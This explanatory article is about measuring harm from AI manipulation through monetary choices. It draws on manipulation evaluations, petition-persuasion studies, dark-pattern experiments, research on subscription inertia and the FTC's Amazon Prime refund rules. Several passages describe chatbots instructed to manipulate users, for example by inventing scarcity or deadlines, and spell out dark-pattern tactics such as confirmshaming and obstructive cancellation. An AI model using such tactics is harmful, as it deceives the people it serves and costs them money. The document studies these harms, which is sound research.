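# Financial loss and costly choices as measures of harm in experiments on AI manipulation

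## What it means to measure manipulation by what it costs

Experiments on AI manipulation test how far an AI system can change people's beliefs and choices, and by what means. Many researchers measure the change with questionnaires. Others measure it through decisions about money, such as buying a product, giving up a bonus, investing or bargaining, and compare participants' decisions with those of people whom the system did not influence. A costly choice is a decision to give up money or something with a money value. Such a choice may or may not leave the participant worse off, and this uncertainty causes much of the difficulty in interpreting these experiments.

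Suppose an experimenter gives a participant, Dana, 10 dollars (called an endowment) to spend in a small online shop, and she keeps whatever she does not spend. The shop sells a branded desk lamp for 6 dollars and a plain one for 3. Dana talks to the shop's chatbot, which has instructions to promote the branded lamp, and then buys the branded lamp.

Before the experimenter can say that the chatbot harmed Dana, he has to define the stake, the influence under test and a control condition. The stake is what Dana can gain or lose by her choice, here up to ten real dollars. The influence has to be described more precisely than "a chatbot", because a bot that lists the features of both lamps and a bot that invents a deadline for a discount are different treatments. In the control condition, people face the same shop and prices without that influence. Suppose 30 of 100 people in the control condition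 buy the branded lamp, against 50 of 100 who talk to the chatbot. The share has risen by 20 percentage points, or two thirds in relative terms, but the experimenter can't tell whether Dana is one of the extra 20 buyers or would have bought the lamp anyway.

That leaves the counterfactual benchmark, the alternative against which the experimenter judges Dana's choice. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical definition, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. They then compare the action with a default that the analyst has to name, such as a placebo for a drug or standard clinical practice for a negligent doctor. For Dana the default might be buying nothing, or buying the plain lamp. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*,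 warn against using a person's state of mind before the conversation as the default, since people change without any manipulation and often for the better. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) disputes the comparison itself and defends a rival definition, under which some acts count as harmful even though the person would have been no better off without them.

A control condition cannot replace the benchmark, because it yields only averages. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. A weak drug cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a strong drug cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way 80 percent survive, so the drugs look equally good in a trial that only counts survivors. But 10 percent of patients who take the strong drug die from it when they would have lived untreated, while the weak drug kills nobody.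 Averages could hide losses caused by chatbots in the same way. If a bot saves half the shoppers 3 dollars and costs the other half 3 dollars, the average is the same as in the control condition.

### Steered, paid, worse off

Steering is influence that moves people towards an option someone else has chosen in advance. A person steered by a chatbot may pay nothing, or may pay and still gain overall. For example, suppose a desk lamp of either kind is worth 8 dollars to Dana, meaning she would knowingly pay at most that much for one. She does not need two.

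| What Dana does after the conversation | What she would have done otherwise | Cash plus lamp | Cash plus lamp otherwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes to prefer the branded lamp, buys nothing | Buy nothing | $10 + $0 = $10 | $10 + $0 = $10 | $0 |
| Buys the branded lamp | Buy nothing | $4 + $8 = $12 | $10 + $0 = $10 | $2 better |
| Buys the branded lamp | Buy the plain lamp | $4 + $8 = $12 | $7 + $8 = $15 | $3 worse |
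| Buys nothing, after the bot runs down the plain lamp | Buy the plain lamp | $10 + $0 = $10 | $7 + $8 = $15 | $5 worse |

If the chatbot only makes Dana prefer the branded lamp, it has steered her, but she has paid nothing. If it steers her into buying a lamp when she would otherwise have bought none, she pays 6 dollars and is better off. If she would otherwise have bought the plain lamp, the same purchase leaves her 3 dollars worse off. The largest loss in the table occurs when Dana spends nothing, so an experimenter who counted only spending would miss it.

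The experimenter can observe the cash but not the 8 dollars, which he has to guess or leave out in most shopping experiments. Some researchers avoid the guess by offering a dominated option, one that pays less than an available alternative whatever happens.

### Manipulation and persuasion

Steering is not always manipulative. In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested one of the company's models on 10,101 people. The paper defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour, and treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person room to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses her capacity to reason by exploiting her biases or misrepresenting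 information. A chatbot that truthfully tells Dana the branded lamp uses half the electricity is persuading her rationally. If it tells her that only one lamp is left while the stockroom is full, it is manipulating her. The distinction comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which concedes that it is hard to apply in practice because many conversations mix the two.

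The same papers distinguish process harm, which comes from how someone influences a person, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm, even when it fails, but does outcome harm only if it changes the person's belief or behaviour in a way that runs against her interests. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still have a harmful outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who, for good reasons, feeds a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. Philosophers still disagree about how bad manipulation is in itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether it is always immoral. Counting money can help measure only outcome harm, and it does so imperfectly. Akbulut and colleagues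 use changes in belief and behaviour as their proxy for outcome harm, which leaves out whether those changes run against the person's interests.

### Why researchers turned to costly choices

Persuasion researchers usually measure attitudes with a rating scale. A participant rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks to a chatbot, and rates it again. The method is cheap and gives fine-grained numbers. Its weakness is that her answer commits her to nothing, so she can move from 40 to 70 out of politeness, or because she has just read a good argument that she will forget before she has to act on it.

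The best evidence that this matters for AI comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 adults, the researchers had chatbots argue for real British petitions, then recorded participants' attitudes and whether they signed with a name and email address. In the later experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen versions in the earlier experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the later one, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue had the largest effect on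 attitudes and the smallest on signatures.

With only fifteen and eight data points, and little difference among the eight strategies in how many signatures they won, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. It is harder to explain the reversal for the factual strategy this way, or the result of an exploratory analysis in which attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. A study that used only an attitude scale could miss the effect on existing supporters. The researchers checked whether supporters had started too near the top of the attitude scale to move further, and found that this did not account for the pattern.

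Other researchers have added a behavioural test for much the same reason. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. They then ran a further experiment with real donations to test whether this advantage extended to behaviour, and found that it did.

Money is also a practical measure because people largely agree on how to count it. Research on dark patterns, which are interface designs that confuse, obstruct or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make, shows this advantage. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) treats false scarcity and fake countdown timers as relatively straightforward cases because the real or potential harm is financial. It describes legal and ethical judgement as harder when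 the harm is a loss of autonomy, emotional distress or a breach of privacy. But how easily a harm can be counted is a poor guide to its importance. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) reports that legal scholars emphasise monetary harm less than researchers in human-computer interaction do, and almost all the papers it reviews discuss harm to autonomy.

### Hypothetical, pretended and real stakes

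The monetary stakes in an experiment can be hypothetical, pretended or real. With hypothetical stakes, participants know that no money is involved. With pretended stakes, they wrongly believe that it is. With real stakes, their payment depends on what they choose. An incentivized design is one in which participants' payment depends, or is said to depend, on their choices, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether the stakes were real or pretended.

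Akbulut and colleagues used the first two grades within a single task. Participants divided a hypothetical 1,000 dollars between two invented funds. They then received a bonus of 1 dollar, which they could keep or stake on the division they had just chosen. They were told that a replay of past market prices would decide the result, but the researchers disclosed in the debriefing after the task that no replay had taken place. The petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues include an example of real stakes. Participants in the earlier experiment received a bonus of between 50 pence and 4 pounds and could give any part of it to the organisation behind the petition.

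People often say they would pay one amount and then pay another when the bill is real. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and most of the definitions collected in the first part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of surveys in which people choose among options, come down to that gap. Pretending that the stakes are real ought to narrow it, if what matters is that participants believe their answer may cost them something. But the second part of the review, which covers attempts to make survey answers feel consequential, reports mixed and inconclusive evidence. Pretended stakes also depend on participants believing the pretence, since a participant who suspects that the charity does not exist is making a hypothetical choice.

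Having real money at stake can also change how people use an AI system. In two experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake on their answers asked for the AI's advice less often than those without. If that holds more widely, an experiment with hypothetical money may overstate how much people rely on a chatbot when their own money is at risk.

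Many experimenters pay bonuses to make participants take the task seriously, not to measure a loss. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 97 papers on decisions that people make with help from AI, found 36 that mention using or varying incentives, mostly for realism, that is, to motivate effort, hold attention or simulate stakes. In such designs, the amount participants end up with may not be a meaningful measure of harm.

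### Reading an odds ratio

Some researchers report effects in percentage points and others as odds ratios, which look larger. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the invented shop, 50 of 100 chatbot users bought the branded lamp, so their odds were 50 to 50, or 1. In the control condition, the odds were 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The odds ratio is 1 divided by 0.43, or roughly 2.3. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

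In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, 713 of the 1,144 participants whose chatbot had explicit instructions to manipulate staked some of the extra bonus, compared with 531 of the 1,020 who had read static cards arguing for one of the funds. That is 62.3 percent against 52.1 percent, a difference of about 10 percentage points. The odds of staking money were 713 to 431 in the chatbot group and 531 to 489 in the control group, which gives an odds ratio of 1.52. The share of people staking money was about a fifth higher in the chatbot group, though the odds ratio is easily misread as "52 percent more likely". If only 2 percent of the control group had staked anything, the same ratio would have meant a rise to 3 percent.

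The chatbot did much better on the hypothetical 1,000 dollars. Among participants who had initially favoured the other fund, 65 percent of those who used the chatbot switched to the fund it promoted, against 35 percent of those who read cards (odds ratio 3.44). This decision measured which fund participants preferred, while the bonus decision measured whether they would back their own plan. Staking the bonus was a monetary commitment, and as participants understood the rules, the dollar could double, stay the same or fall by half.

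## Signing up for and cancelling subscriptions: the dark-pattern experiments

A subscription spreads payment over time, unlike a single stake. The customer agrees once, often to a free month, and then pays in instalments until she cancels. An experimenter can record whether she signs up or keeps paying, but neither directly measures whether she wanted the product. Most research on sign-ups and continued payments concerns ordinary screens and contracts, not chatbots, and it shows that researchers need to know a lot before they can call a payment unwanted.

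### Declining a plan that nobody ordered

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, ran two experiments on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. Strahilevitz describes the set-up in slides of the same title for California's privacy regulator. Participants in the first experiment spent about ten minutes answering questions about their demographics and privacy. They then saw a notice that they would receive a "privacy propensity score", and after a short delay they all read that they had a heightened concern about their privacy.

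The researchers next told each participant that they had worked out who she was from her IP address, phone number and other information. They said that they had partnered with the country's largest identity-theft protection company and had signed her up for a data protection plan. She would pay a monthly fee after a free trial, though she could cancel at any time. In the terms used earlier, these were pretended stakes. The researchers took no money from anyone, and they explained the deception in a debriefing at the end. (Whether experimenters may frighten people with a pretended charge is a separate, ethical question.)

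Three randomly assigned groups then faced different ways of refusing:

- The control group had a plain choice between accepting and declining.
- The mild group first saw "Accept and continue", marked as recommended and already selected, next to "Other options". There was no button for declining. Anyone who chose the other options reached a second screen, where the refusal read "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history".
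- The aggressive group started with the same two screens. Participants who still refused had to get through up to three more, each with further text and a ten-second countdown. A sixth screen asked them to confirm. "Yes" confirmed the refusal, while "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan, so a participant in a hurry could sign up by pressing a button marked "cancel".

| | Plain | Mild | Aggressive |
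|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan, among those who finished | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted the plan, with drop-outs counted as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Left the survey at this stage | n/a | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The second row matters because the aggressive screens drove people away. Of every 100 people who saw them, about 37 accepted and 11 left. Excluding those who left raises the acceptance rate from 37 to 42 percent, even though no more people accepted. The people who left were also probably more reluctant than those who stayed. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but not after one group loses a ninth of its members. Counting drop-outs as refusals restores the original groups and gives a cautious estimate.

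The 37 percent figure may even understate how many people a real company would have billed. According to the cover story, participants were already in the plan and had to act to get out of it, so a customer who closed the window in frustration would have stayed enrolled and paid once the trial ended. On that reading, 48 of every 100 people in the aggressive group would have ended up with the plan. The 37 percent is still the better measure of how many people the screens persuaded or wore down into accepting.

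The aggressive screens also left participants in a worse mood, and Strahilevitz traces this entirely to people who declined. Those who accepted were no more annoyed than people who had accepted on the plain screen. So the process harm fell on people who would have paid nothing, while the possible financial loss fell on people who had no complaint, at least until the first bill. Strahilevitz calls mild dark patterns the most insidious because the mild screens more than doubled acceptance without worsening the average mood. A company that tracked only complaints would not notice their effect.

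### Which patterns, and at what price

Because the aggressive version combined several tactics, the first experiment could not show which of them worked. In the second, with 3,777 participants, the researchers varied the tactics separately by combining four layouts with five wordings. Each participant saw zero, one or two dark patterns, and some saw a third in a follow-up question.

The four layouts were a plain choice, one with acceptance marked as recommended, one with acceptance selected in advance, and one that obstructed refusal with extra screens. The wording was either neutral or used false scarcity (three trial memberships left, and 60 seconds to decide), social proof (1,657 others had supposedly accepted), or confirmshaming, in which the button for declining read "I don't care about protecting my data or credit history." A final version, hidden information, showed the price only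 in small grey type at the bottom of the page. The patterns differed considerably in strength. None of the layouts affected mood, and participants who saw false scarcity or the hidden price were in a better mood than the control group.

After making their choice, half the participants also had to answer a trick question that asked whether they would prefer *not to decline* the free protection. A third (33.4 percent) answered yes, which counted as accepting. When the researchers asked afterwards, only half of those people said they had accepted the plan. The other half, a sixth of everyone who saw the question, had signed up without realising it. This is the closest the two experiments come to showing an unwanted outcome, because people who think they turned the plan down can't have signed up because they were persuaded of its value. Elsewhere, the extra people who accepted may have come to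 see some value in the plan, which the researchers regard as dubious but never asked participants to value in dollars.

The researchers also randomly set the monthly fee at $8.99 or $38.99, with the first month free. The acceptance rate was 19.8 percent at the low price and 17.3 percent at the high price. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about nine times in a hundred). The more expensive plan would have cost an extra $330 in the first year.

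Strahilevitz concludes that dark patterns matter far more than price. That may be right, but participants who were sure they would cancel in time had no reason to care whether the second month cost 9 dollars or 39. Of the participants, 73.7 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month, and 21.1 percent said they definitely would. Strahilevitz thinks these answers greatly overstate how many would really have cancelled. If so, the loss comes as much from forgetting to cancel as from signing up, and an experiment that ends on the day of the sign-up can't measure it.

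### Whether some groups are more vulnerable

In both experiments, less educated participants were more susceptible to the dark patterns. The figures from the second are easy to misread.

| Education | Accepted, control | Accepted, dark patterns | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 points |
| Some college | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 points |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 points |

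Participants with the least education were the least likely to accept in either condition. They count as more susceptible because the dark patterns raised their acceptance rate the most, although looking only at who ended up in the plan would suggest the opposite.

The table also shows a problem with a legal test that Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed in their 2019 draft, which would treat a dark pattern as unlawful in itself if it more than doubles acceptance compared with a neutral design. Both versions in the first experiment would be unlawful under this test. In the second, dark patterns taken together more than doubled acceptance among people with a high school education but raised it by only about a quarter among graduates, so the verdict could depend on who visits the website. It also depends on how many people accept the neutral design, since a rate above 50 percent cannot double.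 Luguri and Strahilevitz concede that the test would miss some harmful designs and want courts to weigh other factors too.

In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a fictitious trading platform that offered users a financial product, and tested three dark patterns on it: confirmshaming; false hierarchy, which gives the seller's preferred option a bold colour and makes the alternative fade into the page; and the roach motel, which is easy to enter and hard to leave. The patterns affected people in every group, and the researchers found only weak evidence that income, education or age made a material difference. They therefore dispute the idea that only some groups need protection.

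The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that dark patterns worked on graduates, and in their first experiment, once they controlled for income and other characteristics, education made a significant difference only with the mild screens. Zac and colleagues used a different product and different patterns. Weak evidence of a difference between groups also doesn't show that they are equal, because detecting such a difference usually takes a much larger sample than detecting the overall effect. On the policy question, though, Zac and colleagues have the stronger case. If every group is susceptible, a rule that protects only the poor or the less educated leaves most of the affected people unprotected. Equally susceptible groups could still be harmed unequally, since the same fee takes a bigger share of a small income.

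Zac and colleagues' other main finding was that fewer people went through with a purchase when asked to pay on the spot. Most earlier studies had stopped once a participant agreed to buy. The 37 percent acceptance rate in the identity-theft experiment might well have been lower if accepting had required a card number. But many companies already hold their customers' card details, and Zac and colleagues expect dark patterns to work best there, because one click completes the purchase. Subscriptions that are already running renew without any action from the customer.

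### Paying because nobody cancelled

Regulators have pursued companies over cancellation as well as sign-up, most prominently in the case over Amazon Prime. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates how much people pay for subscriptions they no longer want by studying what happens when a bank replaces an expired or missing card. The customer usually has to give the subscription company her new details, so a subscription that would have renewed automatically now ends if she does nothing.

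The economists used data from a payment card network to follow subscribers to ten large American services, choosing accounts whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. About 2 percent of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 percent in each of the two months around a replacement. One service lost more than 30 percent of its subscribers at that point. Spending on groceries and petrol with the new card returned to its old level, so it is unlikely that people had simply moved their spending to another card.

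The sudden drop shows that many people were staying subscribed only because staying required no action. To turn it into money, Einav and colleagues needed a model of why people do not act, and they estimated two. Write *v* for what a month of the service is worth to a subscriber minus its price. In both models *v* drifts from month to month:

*v*ₜ = *ρv*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

where *ρ* measures how persistent her valuation is and *ε* is a random change. In the inattention model, she thinks about the subscription in any given month with probability *λ*, and cancels if she thinks about it and *v* is negative. The average estimate of *λ* was 0.18, or one active decision every five or six months. In the switching-cost model she always pays attention, but cancelling costs her *κ* in effort, so she keeps paying until *v* falls below −*κ*.

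Under the first model, inattention raised the companies' revenue by 87 percent on average, ranging from 14 to 230 percent across the ten services. At the most affected service, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months if subscribers had always paid attention. Under the second model, switching costs raised revenue by 120 percent on average.

Whether the extra revenue was a loss to customers depends on whether they forgot their subscriptions or found cancelling too much trouble, and the card data cannot show which. A forgetful subscriber pays for months she would have refused if asked. One who knows about the fee but puts off a tedious phone call also pays for something she doesn't value, but she avoids the effort of cancelling, for which the company may or may not be to blame. Replacing a card can also end a subscription that its owner wanted. About a fifth of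 the accounts that lapsed for at least two months eventually resumed payment, but the revenue simulation assumes that people who leave never return. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention is the larger cause, though they call their evidence circumstantial. In a 2023 version of the paper, they also estimated that people who had taken cash advances on their cards, a rough sign of low financial sophistication, were less attentive. This gives some support to the view that losses are unequal even if everyone is susceptible.

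### What subscribers expect of themselves

All these estimates cover only people who had already subscribed, so they leave out anyone who noticed the trap and didn't subscribe. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) observed both groups in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* by randomising the offer itself. In 2018, about 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper saw one of eight trial offers. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or 99 cents. Half the offers renewed automatically into a paid subscription, and half ended unless the reader renewed. The full price was 19.99 euros a month for two months and 34.99 euros a month after that. To cancel, readers had to contact the publisher by phone, letter, email or web page.

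During the trial period, 35 percent fewer readers subscribed if their offer renewed automatically. In the months after the trial, however, readers in the auto-renewal groups spent 20 to 38 percent more days subscribed than those in the other groups, a difference that disappeared after about a year. Over the whole period, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23 percent. Only 0.28 percent of readers subscribed during the trial weeks, so these large percentage changes apply to a small share of readers. The estimates have also changed between versions, as a 2023 draft by Miller and colleagues put the reduction in subscribers at 10 percent over two years.

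To estimate unwanted subscriptions, Miller and colleagues asked how many people who took the auto-renewing trial would have renewed if it had simply ended. They couldn't observe the same person under both offers, but they could set an upper limit. Suppose two groups of equal size each see one offer, and 65 people take the auto-renewing trial while 100 take the trial that simply ends. Of those 100, 5 choose to renew. If everyone willing to take the auto-renewing trial would also have taken the other one, at most 5 of the 65 would have renewed by choice. So if 25 of the 65 still have a subscription a month later, at least 20 have it only because of the default. In the real data, at least 23.4 percent of those who took the auto-renewing trial had a subscription only because of the default in the first month after the trial.

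Readers' use of the website supports the same conclusion. More than half of the auto-renewed subscribers did not visit it in the two weeks after the trial, and as a group they viewed 62 percent fewer pages than subscribers who had actively renewed. Miller and colleagues estimate that an inert reader who wants to cancel has about an 85 percent chance of failing to do so in any given month. If that chance stayed constant, a reader who wanted to leave when the trial ended would pay for nearly six more months on average, or about 175 euros.

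Yet most of these readers seem to have known that they might not cancel on time. In the researchers' model, 46 percent of readers are inert, and only about 8 percent of those are naive, meaning that they expect to cancel on time. The other inert readers take the auto-renewing trial only if it seems worth the risk of paying too long. This complicates the counterfactual benchmark, because a forgotten month that counts as wasted money in hindsight may be the bad outcome of a gamble that the reader understood and accepted when signing up. Readers who declined the gamble also lost something, because they missed a trial they would have taken on better terms, but payment records don't show that loss.

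The results also do not refute Einav and colleagues, who say that they hold the pool of initial subscribers fixed and that revenue effects would be smaller if people anticipated their own inertia. The results come from a single newspaper that stated its terms openly. If a company hid the renewal in small grey type, even customers aware of their own inertia would have little chance to avoid it.

### Replacing the screen with a conversation

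Everyone in Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild group saw the same two screens. If a chatbot replaces the screens, the experimenter can keep the model and its instructions the same for everyone, but not its replies. A participant who mentions that money is tight will get a different reply from one who asks what the plan covers. The experiment then measures the effect of an instruction, which the chatbot may follow closely or hardly at all, and the experimenter has to read the transcripts to learn what the chatbot told participants.

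Comparing transcripts with one another is risky. If the chatbot invents a deadline mainly for customers who hesitate, the deadline could appear to reduce sales even if it pushed some of them into buying, because those customers were less likely to buy in the first place. Luguri and Strahilevitz avoided this problem by assigning each pattern at random. A chatbot experiment could do the same by randomly assigning instructions to use or avoid false scarcity, then checking how often the chatbot complied. Akbulut and colleagues compared their manipulative chatbot with static cards, so part of any difference may come from having a conversation at all. Adding a control chatbot that just carries out the customer's request would separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of conversation.

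Drop-outs would also need different treatment in sign-up and cancellation experiments. A person who walks away from a chatbot selling a subscription has bought nothing, but someone who gives up halfway through cancelling is still paying, so the experimenter has to count her among the people the chatbot kept.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a chatbot sells a subscription or talks a customer out of cancelling one. The closest AI studies involve single purchases, where the buyer bears the whole cost on the day of the choice. A subscription study would need to ask participants afterwards whether they believe they have signed up or cancelled, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did after their trick question. It would also need to track bills for long enough to catch delayed effects. In the newspaper experiment, automatic renewal appeared to increase subscriptions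 after three months, but that gain disappeared about nine months later.

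## The Amazon Prime case: how a regulator counts the loss

In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer-protection law, sued Amazon over the screens customers used to join and cancel Prime, its subscription for faster delivery, video and music. In a September 2025 settlement, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and put $1.5 billion into a fund for refunds.

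The FTC had to decide which Amazon Prime customers would receive payments, whereas an experimenter can report how many extra people a dark pattern signed up without identifying them.

### From the complaint to the settlement

Prime cost 139 dollars a year or 14.99 a month, according to the FTC's complaint. The agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent, partly through checkout buttons that did not make clear that pressing them meant joining, and had made it difficult to cancel. *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon* (2025), a legal commentary, describes a cancellation process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, interrupted by discount offers and reminders of what Prime included. In internal documents, Amazon called this process the "Iliad Flow", after Homer's epic. The commentary considers the evidence about cancellation much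 stronger than the allegations about sign-up, which it describes as insubstantial.

Judge John Chun decided part of the case on 17 September 2025, shortly before the trial. He found that Amazon had breached the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a federal law on online subscriptions, by taking customers' billing details before telling them all the important terms. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), he left two disputes for the jury. One was whether customers had given informed consent, since there was evidence that the screens did not clearly offer a way to buy without joining Prime. The other was whether cancelling was simple, given that a customer who clicked "End Membership" had to confirm the decision three more times.

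The parties settled before the jury reached a verdict, on the second day of a trial that the court had expected to last thirty, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and said that it and its executives had "always followed the law", in a statement reproduced in AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200*. In its press release, the FTC estimates that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people. The release also quotes Amazon documents in which staff called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The documents suggest that people inside the company knew of the problem, but no court tested the FTC's estimate of how many people it affected.

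### Who counts as harmed

The rules for refunds are in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025). They cover American customers who, between 23 June 2019 and 23 June 2025, did at least one of two things:

- They joined Prime through a "challenged enrollment flow". There were four of these: the Universal Prime Decision Page, the page for choosing a shipping option, the Prime Video sign-up, and the single-page checkout.
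- They tried to cancel online and failed, either because they started the process without finishing it or because they accepted an offer to stay by mistake.

Neither fact shows that a customer didn't want Prime. Many people presumably read the offer at checkout and liked it, and some who began to cancel changed their minds after seeing a reminder of the benefits. Under the order, a customer therefore qualifies only if she also used few "Prime benefits", meaning goods or services she received because she was a member. Fast free delivery doesn't count if she would have had the same speed free without Prime, so Amazon can't treat an ordinary parcel as proof that she valued her membership.

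The 2025 order set two thresholds for refunds. Customers who had joined through a challenged screen and used no more than three benefits in any 12-month period got their fees back automatically, up to 51 dollars. Other eligible customers who had used no more than ten could submit a claim confirming that they had joined unintentionally, had tried and failed to cancel, or both. Amazon refunded fees from the start of the membership for an unintended sign-up, but only fees paid after the first attempt to cancel for a failed cancellation. The 51-dollar cap applied to both kinds of claim.

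In September 2026 the court approved a revision that raised the use threshold to 20 and removed the requirement to file a claim. The FTC's refund page now lists a maximum total refund of $200 per person.

| Prime benefits used in any 12-month period | 2025 order | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Automatic refund after a challenged sign-up; otherwise by claim | Automatic refund |
| 4 to 10 | Refund by claim | Automatic refund |
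| 11 to 20 | No refund | Automatic refund |
| More than 20 | No refund | No refund |

### Testing the rule on invented customers

Suppose a customer joins Prime by accident at checkout and doesn't notice. Over the next year she orders 25 things, and each arrives a day or two sooner than it would have without Prime. She would have paid at most a dollar a parcel for the faster delivery, so she has paid 139 dollars for something worth 25 dollars to her and is 114 dollars worse off. She gets no refund under either version of the order, because the deception led her to use Prime's benefits and that use disqualifies her.

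Another customer sees the same page, understands it, and joins for a month to get a birthday present delivered on time. He also watches one film, then cancels. He has used two benefits and considers the $14.99 he paid a fair price. Amazon automatically refunds all of it without anyone asking him whether he meant to join.

The order may also exclude a customer who wants to leave. Suppose she used Prime every week for two years, then tried to cancel, gave up on the third page and never used it again. Her attempt to cancel is better evidence that she didn't want the subscription than low use would be. But if "any 12-month period" in the order means every such period, her two years of weekly use disqualify her. If it means at least one, a later year without use is enough for her to qualify. The wording allows either reading, though the stricter one seems more natural.

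These mistakes would matter less if most people who rarely used Prime had not wanted the membership. This is plausible, since the newspaper's auto-renewed subscribers read much less than those who had chosen to renew. But Miller and colleagues randomised the offer, whereas the order has no comparable group of Prime customers, so it cannot establish how many people who used three benefits, or twenty, had joined knowingly. Some people also pay for a service they expect to use only occasionally.

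The case for a refund gets weaker as the threshold rises. Three benefits a year could be three films watched out of curiosity. Twenty a year is about one every two and a half weeks, and it's harder to believe that someone who used Prime that regularly didn't know she was a member, though she may still have joined by mistake. Raising the threshold includes more people who were deceived, but also more who weren't.

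The FTC and Amazon had a practical reason to raise the threshold, since too little money had gone out. The 2025 order already required Amazon to pay more people automatically if customers had received less than $1 billion after the claims process. Amazon had to start with people who had used no more than four benefits, then five, and so on until the total reached $1 billion. So whether a customer who had used seven benefits counted as harmed without filing a claim depended partly on how many other people had already accepted payment. That is a sensible way to distribute a fund, but an experimenter who used the threshold to measure harm would be relying on a number chosen to get the money paid out.

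Dropping the claim form involves a similar trade-off. Einav and colleagues' work on forgotten subscriptions suggests that people who don't get round to cancelling may not get round to filling in a form either, so requiring one would exclude many of the people the fund was for. But a customer who had joined on purpose had an honest reason not to fill it in. Levine (2026), in *Amazon Prime Settlement Deadline Passed*, reports that eligible people who received a form and never returned it will now be paid automatically, although Amazon cannot tell which of them forgot and which had nothing to claim.

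### What the money adds up to

The original cap of 51 dollars was 37 percent of a yearly fee, or about three and a half monthly payments. Paying that amount to each of the FTC's 35 million people would cost 1.785 billion dollars, 285 million more than the fund. An equal split of the fund would have given each person about 43 dollars.

The FTC's press release describes the refunds as "full relief" for those 35 million people. That could be true only if their average loss was no more than 43 dollars, a little under three months of Prime. This is possible, since many people may have noticed the first charge and cancelled. But if each of them had paid one unwanted yearly fee, the total would have been nearly 4.9 billion dollars. Because of the cap, the least attentive customers also recover the smallest share of their losses. Someone who forgot about Prime and paid the 139-dollar fee three times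 lost up to 417 dollars and got 12 percent of it back, while a customer who joined for a month to send a present got everything back.

The fund turned out to be large enough because many people did not accept their refunds. According to the FTC's refund page, Amazon had issued more than 845 million dollars by September 2026. At no more than 51 dollars each, that is at least 16.5 million payments. Mint's *Amazon Prime users in US could get more cash* reports, from court records, that customers had accepted considerably less than Amazon had issued. The amount accepted is the better measure of money returned, because a refund compensates customers only if they accept it. Under the 2025 order, any money left in the fund at the end would go back to Amazon.

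CBS News' *Amazon Prime customers could get $200 refunds in expanded FTC deal* reports that payments to people with 11 to 20 benefits began on 1 October 2026. If accepted payments are still below a required threshold by February 2027, customers who took an earlier refund can receive up to 149 dollars more. Levine says the size of this second payment depends on how much of the fund other people leave unclaimed. A customer who lost 139 dollars may therefore get back 51 dollars or the whole fee, depending on other people's claims rather than on what happened to her.

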